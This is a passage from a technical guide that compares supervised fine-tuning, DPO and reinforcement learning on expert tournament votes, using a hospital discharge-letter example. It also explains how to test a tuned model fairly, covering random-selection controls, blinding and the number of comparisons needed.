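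In RLHF, the losing letters are used only to train the reward model. The generator learns from the faults in its own latest letters, which the reward model scores. This is an advantage over DPO when training removes one fault and introduces another, because DPO's recorded pairs don't contain the new fault. But the reward model has to score letters with the new fault correctly without having been trained on nurses' votes about it.

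### Scoring new outputs

Even if the hospital never runs reinforcement learning, it could use a reward model to pick the best of eight letters for each new patient, or to choose which two letters a nurse should compare next. An SFT model can calculate how probable a letter is, but its training doesn't teach it to rank a good letter above a typical one.

A DPO model can rank outputs for the same prompt, using β log(*p*/*q*) as the score. Wallace and colleagues tested this on pairs of pictures that people had already judged. Rankings from SDXL, tuned by DPO, matched people's choices on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 64.2% for PickScore, a purpose-built scorer, even though PickScore's training data included the test pairs. The figure for the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 was only 60.8%.

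Scoring with a DPO model is slower, since each picture has to go through both the tuned and the frozen model at several noise levels. Because *Z*(*x*) is missing, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. They can be used to choose the better of two letters about one patient, but not to find the weakest letters of the week. A reward model trained only on matches has a similar weakness, because no match compares letters about different patients.

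### When the votes are wrong

#### Scattered errors

If the wrong letter wins a bracket, SFT trains the model on a somewhat weaker letter that the reviewing nurse has still approved. DPO trains the model toward that letter and also away from the better one.

DPO's weighting makes wrong votes more damaging. It weights each vote by the chance the model gave the other letter of winning. If the model gives the better letter a 90% chance, a correct vote gets a weight of 0.1 and a wrong vote gets 0.9. Nine correct votes are then needed to balance one wrong vote, so if 10% of votes on similar pairs are wrong, the model stops at 90%, which is reasonable. But if training repeats the same pairs many times, the model can start to memorise the wrong votes.

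Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, compared DPO with a method that uses votes to repair the SFT data. Iterative label refinement starts with a set of prompts and answers of doubtful quality and repeats these steps:

1. Split the set in half and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't see.
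3. Ask a rater to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing one if it loses. Limit the replacements to a small share of the set, such as 15%.
4. Train the original model again on the repaired set.

In most experiments, a small language model wrote the starting answers and another small model voted, and both made many mistakes. The researchers used the resulting data to train larger models on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Repairing the data beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model. DPO improved little or not at all on the first round of SFT, and sometimes made the model worse.

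The KL penalty seems to explain DPO's failure. On the mathematics task, a small β let the model follow the wrong votes too closely. A large β prevented this, but also prevented the large changes needed to unlearn the errors in the starting data. When the researchers replaced the votes with ones that were always correct, DPO worked, and worked best with a small β. When the starting answers were correct too, DPO improved the model and there was no need to repair the data.

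Ye and colleagues also compared the methods using human workers. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Over two rounds of 1,000 votes per method, a 70-billion-parameter model improved faster with repaired data than with DPO. The results were most like those of the simulations with poor starting answers and reliable votes, so the workers apparently compared answers well even in a hurry.

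The hospital is in a better position than these workers. Its starting letters have already won a bracket and passed a review, so they need less repair, and a majority vote of three nurses is fairly reliable. The study is therefore a reason to prefer SFT when votes are poor, but it doesn't show that SFT would beat DPO on good tournament data. It also didn't include a separate reward model with reinforcement learning.

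The repair method does suggest a smaller second round, in which each of the hospital's 250 winning letters could face one new challenger. That takes 250 matches, compared with 1,750 for another 250 brackets. Raters would still need to vote, because the model got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking a rater.

#### Shared preferences

A preference that all the raters share is more dangerous when training can amplify it. Suppose 5% of candidate letters are longer than 400 words, and nurses give these a bonus of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale although patients find them no better. The table shows the target share of long letters under each method.

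| Method | Share of long letters |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 5% |
| SFT on the winners of eight-letter knockouts | 9% |
| RLHF or DPO with β at 1 | 8% |
| RLHF or DPO with β at 0.1 | 89% |

(The last two rows assume that training learns the bonus exactly and reaches its target.)

The difference comes from β, because a small β lets training greatly amplify any advantage in score, whether it reflects real merit or a scoring mistake. RLHF can therefore improve a model by more than one round of SFT can, but it also needs a more trustworthy source of scores. Repeated rounds of SFT would build up the same bias, but the hospital would see new letters and collect new votes between rounds.

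### What each route costs

The votes cost the same for every route, so the differences lie in computing and engineering.

| Route | Models in use during training | Data | New outputs during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One | 250 winners | None |
| DPO | Two, one of them frozen | Up to 1,750 observed pairs from the same brackets | None |
| RLHF | Three or four | 2,688 pairs for the reward model, plus any notes for the generator | Thousands or more |

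RLHF uses the generator, a frozen copy of it and a reward model. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, adds a fourth model, which predicts how well an output will score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) avoids the need for this model by generating several outputs for each prompt and comparing each one's score with the group's average.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute mainly because the generator has to keep producing outputs. Flow-GRPO, a version for image generators, took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train, according to its developers, although a newer method reached a similar benchmark score in about 90 hours on faster chips. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the compute used in training with the compute needed to generate 16 pictures per prompt and let a model pick one. Picking from 16 takes 16.4 times as much compute per prompt as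 making one picture, so a trained model that makes one picture per prompt needs about 134,000 prompts to save each 1,000 GPU-hours used in training. A studio that handled 500 briefs a week would need about five years to reach that number.

DPO is much closer to SFT in the resources it needs, but it requires more careful tuning. β and the learning rate interact, and training slightly too long can ruin the model, as the infertility study below shows.

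### Evidence from image generators

No published study seems to have trained models with all three methods on the same expert tournament votes, so the evidence comes from comparisons that each cover part of the question.

#### SFT and DPO on the same pairs

Wallace and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of website users' votes between pairs of pictures. After they removed ties, 851,293 pairs remained, covering 58,960 prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the stronger SDXL on the pairs by DPO, and on the winning pictures alone by SFT.

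Five crowd workers judged each comparison between DPO-tuned and untuned SDXL, and the majority preferred the tuned model's picture 70.0% of the time on one set of prompts and 64.7% on another. Any amount of SFT, by contrast, made SDXL worse. SFT did improve Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the SFT-tuned model won 55.5% of comparisons with the untuned one. The DPO-tuned model won 59.8%, though the two figures may come from different prompts.

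Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast to the source of the pictures, which came from two other models that were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worse than the final SDXL. SFT teaches a model to imitate the winners, so it made SDXL's pictures worse. DPO could still learn from the difference between a winner and a loser, even when SDXL could have made a better picture than either.

A tournament among a model's own outputs avoids this problem because the winners are, on average, better than its usual output. But reusing old votes to train a different model could bring the problem back. If the hospital switches to a better model next year, SFT on this year's winning letters could make the new model worse, while DPO on this year's pairs might still help.

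Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same votes and added their own method. They argue that ordinary DPO suits ranking better than image generation. Once the model separates a pair, the steps shrink quickly, and training seems finished before the model has learned fine detail. Linear-DPO makes three changes:

- The size of a step falls in a straight line as the model gets better at a pair, not along a steep curve.
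- The steps never shrink to zero.
- The reference model slowly follows the model in training instead of staying frozen.

The table shows average scores from HPSv3, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer.

| Model and prompts | Untuned | SFT | DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 3.71 | 4.73 | 4.38 | 5.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PartiPrompt | 3.87 | 5.33 | 4.57 | 5.78 |
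| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPDv2 | 5.39 | 10.06 | 7.12 | 11.09 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 6.66 | 6.01 | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| SDXL, PartiPrompt | 6.43 | 5.85 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 10.61 | 10.23 | 11.29 | 11.36 |

SFT again harmed SDXL. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, SFT beat ordinary DPO here and on all five other automatic measures, which seems to contradict the earlier result. One possible reason is that Wallace and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT about a twentieth of their DPO rate, so their SFT may have changed the model less. The earlier comparisons also relied on human judges, while these used automatic scores.

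Both studies indicate that SFT works when the winners are better than the model's usual output, which is the more useful point for a tournament. Neither shows which method would do better on a small set of expert votes. In the closest test, a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues used DPO to tune Dreamlike, one of the two models behind the dataset, on pairs of its own pictures. Dreamlike improved only a little, and they didn't try SFT on the same winners.

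They also found that DPO works better with cleaner votes. When PickScore relabelled the pairs before DPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5's win rate rose from 59.8% to 63.3%. A scorer trained on many people's votes probably smooths out some individual mistakes. The hospital has only a few thousand expert votes, which is much less data for training such a scorer.

#### What selection can't reach

A tournament can only select outputs that the model sometimes produces, and Bhatnagar measured how much this limit matters. The study compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that Flow-GRPO had trained to draw the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. For each of 398 new prompts, a person looked through up to eight pictures from the untuned model, stopping at the first correct one. People also judged one picture per prompt from the trained model.

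| Prompts | One picture from the trained model | Untuned model, a person choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 319 that don't specify a position | 75.9% correct | 76.2%, from up to three pictures |
| 79 that specify a position, such as one object left of another | 92.4% correct | 51.9%, from up to eight pictures |

On most prompts, then, a person with three pictures to choose from did as well as reinforcement learning. On position prompts, choosing from eight was far behind. (The comparison may slightly favour the untuned model, because one person judged its pictures for a prompt one after another.)

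The trained model solved 20 prompts that the untuned model failed in 128 attempts, while the reverse happened for only three. With 1,024 attempts, the untuned model solved half of the 20. If a good poster turns up once in 300 attempts, fewer than 3% of eight-picture brackets will contain one, so 60 briefs would yield one or two examples. Reinforcement learning generates far more pictures and can reward each rare success.

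This is good evidence for reinforcement learning when a program can check the result, but no program can check whether a discharge letter is kind. The reward here came from an object detector rather than people's votes, and a reward model trained on a few thousand matches would be much less dependable. Bhatnagar also didn't fine-tune a model on the chosen pictures, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from them through SFT, only what selection can supply as training data.

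The choice of judge affected the result too. When a model picked one of 16 pictures from the untuned model, people rated the pick correct 5.5 percentage points less often than a picture from the trained model. The gap was 10.8 points under an automatic judge similar to the training reward. Under an automatic judge similar to the model that did the picking, the untuned model was 0.5 points ahead.

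### Evidence from medicine

#### Reward-guided training and DPO

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, used the same feedback in two ways. They wanted realistic pictures of 20 skin diseases for training diagnostic software. A dermatologist wrote a checklist of five criteria for each disease, covering the location, type, shape, colour and texture of the marks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked two generated pictures at a time, and the one that met more criteria won. The researchers used 1,024 pairs.

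One method trained a reward model and then fine-tuned the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with high scores. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Medical experts then checked 200 images from each model against the criteria.

| Method | Pictures meeting at least three criteria | Accuracy of diagnostic software trained with the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, starting from real photographs | 18.5% | 31.5% |
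| Reward-guided fine-tuning | 38.9% | 33.5% |
| DPO | 55.5% | 38.3% |

(The software was 29.3% accurate without any generated pictures.)

DPO's lead is too large to be explained by chance in which pictures the experts saw. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO copes better with little feedback because it doesn't need a separate reward model. Another possible reason is that DPO also learns from the losing pictures. The reward-guided route gave low-scoring pictures little weight but never pushed the generator away from them, so in this respect it was closer to SFT than to full RLHF.

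The experiment is relevant to projects whose experts can write down what they want. It didn't test SFT on the winners alone, and GPT-4o did the voting, using criteria from experts. The quality of those criteria mattered a lot. When the researchers replaced each checklist of criteria with a single sentence, DPO raised the software's accuracy by 3.5 points instead of 9.0.

#### SFT and reinforcement learning in infertility care

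A comparison of language models suggested the opposite about SFT. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model to recommend a diagnosis and treatment plan and explain its reasoning. They then trained one copy of this SFT model further with DPO and another with GRPO. The GRPO reward depended on whether four items, such as the type of treatment and the starting dose of a hormone, matched the patient's chart.

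GRPO did slightly better than SFT on the automatic tests, averaging 77.1% accuracy against 76.7% over three items. But when two specialists read answers for 100 cases without knowing their source, they chose the SFT model's answer as best in 51.2% of cases, GRPO's in 26.2% and the plan from the patient's chart in 22.6%.

The specialists' preference for SFT over GRPO is suggestive, but it rests heavily on one of them, who preferred SFT in 77.5% of direct comparisons. The other preferred it in only 54%. Their separate ratings of reasoning and feasibility also favoured SFT, but by only about 0.1 on a five-point scale, and the differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GRPO's answers contained unsupported statements slightly less often, at 15% compared with 18.5%.

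The most likely explanation is that the reward ignored something the specialists valued. It scored only the final items, not the clarity of the reasoning or the coherence of the plan. A reward model trained on the specialists' votes might have avoided this. The study is best read as a warning about narrow rewards. It isn't evidence for training on winners, because the SFT data weren't tournament winners but decisions from patients' charts combined with reasoning written by an AI model.

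After one pass through the pairs, the DPO model chose the right type of treatment 75% of the time, but after two passes this fell to 12%. Even after one pass, the model had become much worse at the initial diagnosis, where the share of answers with at least one correct element fell from 87% to 41%. A team that tries DPO should save a copy of the model several times during each pass and test everything the model needs to do, because it can do well on one task after getting much worse at another.

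### Which route to choose

SFT is the best place for the hospital to start, because the hospital has a few hundred prompts and its model already writes usable letters about half the time. Someone can also read all 250 training letters in a few days and remove any that contain an error, whereas nobody can read a reward model to find out what it has learned. If the tuned model's output shows an odd pattern, the team can look for the same pattern in the training letters.

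DPO is attractive when the votes are reliable and the losers have clear faults the model should avoid. It also makes better use of a small number of prompts, since each bracket yields several pairs, and it can learn from old pairs even when a newer model already produces better outputs. The studies of SDXL and skin diseases are the best evidence for DPO.

Reinforcement learning makes the most sense when good outputs are too rare for a bracket to find but a dependable scorer can recognise them. Software that must pass tests fits this description better than posters do. Reinforcement learning also suits a large service, where training costs little compared with generating several candidates for every user. A team with only a few thousand votes on matters of taste meets neither condition.

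### Combining the routes

#### SFT first, then DPO

The three methods can be combined, and many projects run SFT before DPO. The hospital could fine-tune on its 250 winners, freeze a copy of the result as the new reference model, and then run DPO on pairs from the same brackets. Fine-tuning makes good letters more likely. DPO then pushes the model away from the remaining faults, while its penalty keeps the model close to the frozen copy, which already imitates the winners.

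As in any DPO run, the winner and a clearly worse letter make a better pair than the two finalists. Pairs add little if they show a fault that SFT has already removed. The hospital could generate eight new letters per note from the tuned model, but those letters would need new votes.

Using the same votes for both SFT and DPO also applies the nurses' shared preferences twice. If they favour length and SFT has raised the share of long letters from 5% to 9%, DPO starts from 9% and raises it further.

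Ye and colleagues propose a related combination, repairing the SFT data over several rounds before using DPO or PPO. They expect this to help because the model would have fewer errors to unlearn, but they haven't tested it.

#### A reward model that chooses more examples

A team can also train a reward model and use it only for selection. The hospital would train one on its 2,688 matches and use it to pick the best of eight letters for each of several thousand more notes. Nurses would accept or reject the picks, and the accepted ones would be used for SFT. This gives the hospital many more examples without the instability of reinforcement learning, and a person still sees every letter before it is used for training. The reward model's mistakes also can't grow during training, because training doesn't push the generator towards letters that exploit them.

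#### Tournaments as the reward

*Tournament-GRPO* runs the tournament during reinforcement learning. The generator writes eight answers to a research question, and a model judges a knockout among them. Each answer gets one point for every match it wins. The software repeats the knockout several times, drawing a new bracket for the same eight answers each time, then scales the total points so that the highest total becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

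After a single bracket, the champion has three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four none. The scaled rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.29 across the eight outputs. GRPO expresses each reward as a distance from this average in standard deviations, which puts the champion at +2.0, the runner-up at +1.1, the semi-finalists at +0.1 and the first-round losers at −0.8. Training makes the champion and runner-up more likely and the first-round losers less likely, so GRPO, unlike SFT, uses the whole bracket.

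Repeating the draw gives a good answer another chance if it met the eventual winner in the first round. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and tested the resulting models on Deep Research Bench, a set of tasks that require long reports.

| Reward | Judge's decisions per question | Training time | Score after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each answer (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 h | 39.0 |
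| Round robin | 28 | 89 h | 46.3 |
| One bracket | 7 | 60 h | 42.4 |
| Two brackets | 14 | 63 h | 51.0 |
| Three brackets | 21 | 68 h | 52.3 |
| Four brackets | 28 | 73 h | 46.3 |

(The untrained model scored 32.1.)

Comparing answers clearly worked better than scoring them separately in this test. The advantage of brackets over a round robin is less certain. Adding a fourth bracket lowered the score by six points for no obvious reason, but after a second pass four brackets scored higher than three, at 55.0 against 47.8. Six of the ten tournament settings beat the round robin at that stage. Each result comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be chance. The model that judged the brackets also scored the test, which could favour any method that learned to produce answers that model rates highly.

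Human experts couldn't replace the model judge. The first pass had 600 steps with 16 questions each, so three brackets per question required about 200,000 decisions. At the pace and pay of the *TASTE* designers, who compared pictures, those decisions would take more than 1,300 hours and cost about $120,000. Comparing long reports would take far longer. A team with expert votes could use them to choose and calibrate the model judge, but the model would still decide almost every match.

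## Testing whether the tuned model is better

A falling training loss shows that the model is getting better at reproducing the winning letters, but its new letters may not be better. To find out whether they are, the hospital needs people to compare them with other models' letters.

### A fair test

The tuned model and a comparison model each write one letter for the same discharge note, and a nurse votes for the better one. The tuned model's win rate is its share of the votes, and a win rate of 50% means nurses prefer neither model on average.

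The notes should be new, come from patients who don't appear in the training set, and include the hospital's usual mix of routine and complicated stays. Public test sets are a poor substitute because the original model may have been trained on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, describes a model that could reconstruct 54.6% of a well-known mathematics test when given 60% of each problem. Training with random rewards raised the model's score on that test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other families of model. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one explanation is that the model had memorised the problems.

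The nurses should be new too. The model has learned the tournament nurses' preferences, so they might favour its letters even if other nurses wouldn't. As in the tournament, the software should hide which model wrote each letter and randomly choose which letter goes on each side for every vote. Both models should run at the settings the hospital will use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

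Bhatnagar's comparison of selection with reinforcement learning is a good example to follow. The labellers didn't know the study's hypotheses or which model had made a picture. In one check, the same person judged both models' pictures for a prompt, so a strict labeller affected both models alike. Bhatnagar also chose the main settings and a single primary test before generating any test pictures. Without such a plan, a team that tests five saved copies of a model has up to a 12% chance of finding at least one that looks significantly better by luck.

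A tournament bracket works best with one overall question, but a final test can use several. In *Alchemist* (2025), three experts compared images on relevance to the text, visual appeal, complexity and defects, and a majority decided each criterion. Separate answers could show, for instance, that the tuned model's letters had become warmer but less complete. The experts could also declare ties, which do less harm in a final test than in a knockout.

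### Three comparison models

| Comparison model | What a win for the tuned model rules out |
|---|---|
| The original model, one letter per note | Training made no difference or did harm |
| The original model, best of eight letters | Selection without training would do as well |
| A copy tuned on randomly chosen candidates | Any extra training would have helped as much |

The original model should run at its own best settings. Otherwise, the tuned model could win only because someone chose better settings for it.

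The tuned model can be useful without beating best-of-eight selection. Training aims to reproduce the letters that selection would pick, so a 50% win rate against best-of-eight selection would be a complete success, and the tuned model generates only one letter per note. If nurses select the best of eight, the comparison shows how close training came to its target. The selection can also be done by a model judge, in which case the hospital is comparing two systems it could run in practice.

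#### The random-selection control

For the third comparison model, the engineers use the control suggested earlier for the posters. They train a copy of the original model, with the same settings and number of passes, on one random candidate from each bracket that supplied a training letter.

*Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* uses this control to test QZLoRA, a method for selecting training pictures of a topic, such as the mountain bluebird. A language model turns the topic's Wikipedia article into a multiple-choice quiz, and a picture ranks higher if it helps a model answer more of the questions. For each of 60 topics, the researchers tuned an image generator on the best pictures and, separately, on random pictures of the same topic. They then graded five new pictures per topic with the same quiz.

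| Image generator | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.4% |
| Tuned on 15 random pictures | 46.7% |
| Tuned on the 2 best pictures | 50.0% |
| Tuned on the 15 best pictures | 55.0% |

Selection added about 8 points, and training on any pictures of the topic added 11. Without the random pictures for comparison, selection would seem to have added almost 20. Scores varied a lot between topics, but the margin of error on the 8 points is only about 7, so selection probably helped.

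The study has two weaknesses as evidence for selection. It used the same quiz to choose the pictures and grade the results, and no people judged the results. The pictures also came from outside the model, so even randomly chosen ones could teach it what a mountain bluebird looks like.

Fine-tuning a model on its own unselected outputs can improve it a lot. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had six language models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions without checking whether they were correct. One model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the other five gained 2.1 to 7.5 points. Adjusting the temperature of the original models produced little of this gain. Researchers who ran a tournament and compared the tuned model only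 with the original could therefore credit the judges with a gain that fine-tuning on unselected outputs would also have produced.

Training on unselected outputs can also make a model worse. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), training a model on its unfiltered solutions lowered its coding scores, while training it on solutions it checked itself raised them. Training on unselected pictures also did harm in GameLabel-10K.

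Selection may add little even when it helps. In *One RL to See Them All* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on random data was competitive with one trained on the same amount of curated data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with methods that choose fine-tuning examples by difficulty, and random selection was often the best. Neither study used expert votes, but their results are a reason not to assume that a tournament was worth running.

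Nurses should compare the two tuned copies directly, because comparing each one with the original model gives a less precise result. For example, if each copy faces the original 400 times and one wins 60% and the other 55%, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. A direct comparison with 400 votes has a margin of error of 5 points.

The hospital could also train a copy of the model on random candidates that a nurse has accepted. If the nurse accepts half the candidates, finding 250 acceptable letters takes about 500 reviews, compared with 5,250 votes for 250 brackets with three votes per match. If this copy did as well as the one trained on winners, the hospital could skip the tournament next time.

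### How many comparisons to run

If *p* is the win rate and *n* is the number of independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is 5 points with 400 comparisons and 11 points with 80. The hospital's 80 held-out notes are too few, because if the tuned model won 60% of them, the true win rate could be from 49% to 71%. Adding test notes takes fairly little work, since each needs only one vote per comparison model. With 400 notes and three comparison models, the nurses would cast 1,200 votes, which would take 40 hours at two minutes each.

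Before the test, the team should also work out how likely it is to detect a real improvement. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the formula

*n* = (1.96 + *z*)² / (4δ²)

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, and *z* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference or 1.28 for a 90% chance.

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance | Comparisons for a 90% chance |
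|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons.

The hospital can sensibly plan for a win rate of 55% to 60%. With three votes per match, the winner of a bracket of eight is better than a fresh letter about 80% of the time. If the tuned model wrote letters as good as the winners, and each vote had a 75% chance of going to the better letter, its win rate would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. The tuned model will probably fall somewhat short of that.

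Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. A pilot this small can show that a difference is large, but it is a poor basis for choosing the size of the main test. If the tuned model wins 56% of 50 votes, the formula gives about 730 comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting a difference, but the true win rate could be anything from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide what improvement would be worth having and size the test to detect it. If the test then finds no significant difference, the team should report the margin of error rather than conclude that the models are equal.

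#### Several votes on one prompt

Suppose five nurses vote on each of the 80 pairs of letters. This gives 400 votes, but they contain less information than 400 votes that are each on a different note. If the tuned model writes a poor letter for one note, most of the five nurses will vote against it, so their votes partly repeat one another.

With *K* votes on each pair, the equivalent number of independent votes is

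total votes / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two nurses' votes on the same pair. When the votes split about evenly, ρ is close to Krippendorff's alpha. With an alpha of 0.25, about the level in *DesignPref*, the 400 votes are worth 200 independent ones, and the margin is 7 points instead of 5. Even with unlimited votes on these 80 pairs, the margin would stay above 5 points. Writing new letters for each vote would help a little, but the test would still cover only 80 notes.

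Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) can calculate them. The grouping is easy to overlook when a study reports many votes. *FOCUS* (2025) collected 2,000 votes on generated images from 50 people, but it used only 150 prompts, with one image per method for each prompt.

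Votes by the same nurse are related too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking raters' habits into account made differences between models less significant, so tests needed more votes. If one nurse casts every vote, the test measures that nurse's taste, however many notes it includes. Even if the correlation between every two votes is only 0.001, no number of votes is worth more than 1,000 independent ones. It is therefore better to have 20 nurses cast 20 votes each than two nurses cast 200 each.

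#### Checking that outputs are good enough

A high win rate doesn't show that the letters are fit to send, so nurses should also accept or reject each letter on its own. Both models should write letters for the same notes, because some notes are hard for any model. Suppose nurses accept 60% of the original model's letters and 70% of the tuned model's on 200 notes. If the two sets are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 9 points. If the results are compared note by note, and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to under 7 points.

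### Two evaluations by medical experts

Expert evaluations are often small, and two studies of generated medical images show what small tests can and can't establish. In *CRAFT*, Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with rewards from a medical AI model. Two physicians then ranked chest X-rays from several methods for 100 randomly selected cases. They saw the target diagnosis and the images, which were in random order without the methods' names. Their instructions were to consider clinical plausibility, match to the diagnosis, anatomy and image quality, and not to guess which method had made each image.

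CRAFT's image came first in 67% of cases, with a margin of error of about 9 points if the two physicians' rankings of a case count as one observation. Because first place means beating every other method, CRAFT also won at least 67% of its comparisons with each rival. The blinding, random order and published instructions are worth copying. But two physicians are too few to represent physicians in general, and they judged only one of the study's four image types. Chung and colleagues call the result supporting evidence, not clinical validation.

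*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' preferences to train an image generator for under-represented patient groups. In a separate blinded test, an expert saw 20 pairs for each of three image types and chose the image in each pair that better showed the disease's features.

| Type of image | Generated image preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 17 of 20 (85%) | 62% to 97% |
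| Chest X-ray | 11 of 20 (55%) | 32% to 77% |
| Brain MRI | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9% to 49% |

The expert clearly preferred the generated skin images and the original brain scans, but the chest X-ray result is compatible with a strong preference either way. The intervals describe only this expert's choices. Another dermatologist might have chosen differently, and the study does not report a measure of agreement between raters.

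A larger problem is that the test doesn't show whether the physicians' preferences improved the generator, because each pair compared a generated image with an original medical image rather than with one from the untuned generator. The question may also have favoured images with exaggerated signs of disease, which could explain why generated skin images beat real ones so often.

### Common failures

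| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower variety | Several outputs for one prompt share a layout or an idea | Make fewer passes, add winners in other styles, and start later rounds from the original model |
| Imitation of one rater's taste | The model wins with that rater but not with new ones | Retrain without the brackets that rater decided, and spread votes over more raters |
| Gains only on training prompts | The win rate is much higher on training prompts than on new ones | Make fewer passes and collect more prompts |
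| Lost abilities | Scores fall on tasks outside the curated set | Mix in general examples, or remove the adapter for other tasks |
| Gains only with a model judge | The judge's win rate rises but people's doesn't | Have people make the final decision, and use different judges for selection and testing |

A test with one output per prompt can't reveal a loss of variety. The studio could generate four posters per brief with each model and ask designers which set is more varied. For tasks with right answers, a team can compare the success rate in one attempt with the rate in five. Before training, the model that improved most in Zhang and colleagues' study solved 18% of hard problems in one attempt and 31% in five. After training, it solved 34% in one attempt and 54% in five. The extra attempts added 20 percentage points after training, up from 13 before, so the model wasn't simply repeating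 one approach.

To check whether the tuned model is imitating the tournament nurses, the hospital can have them vote on some of the test notes too. With 200 votes from each group, a gap of more than 10 points between the model's win rates in the two groups would be a warning. Results for individual nurses are too noisy for this, because a win rate based on 20 votes has a margin of error of 22 points.

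A model can also copy its training examples when it responds to new prompts. Chung and colleagues measured how close each generated image was to the nearest training image and to the nearest real image outside the training set. If the model had copied, its images would have been much closer to the training images, but the two distances were almost equal. The hospital could similarly compare each generated letter with the 30 winning letters it kept out of training and with 30 random letters from the training set. The two sets should be the same size, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

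The final test should not use any model judge that helped choose the training data. Chung and colleagues used one model to provide rewards, another to calculate the main scores, and a third, from a different family, to check those scores. Human votes are still needed, because the two kinds of automatic judge in Bhatnagar's study differed from people in opposite directions.

If the hospital changes the training because of a test result, it needs new notes for the next test.
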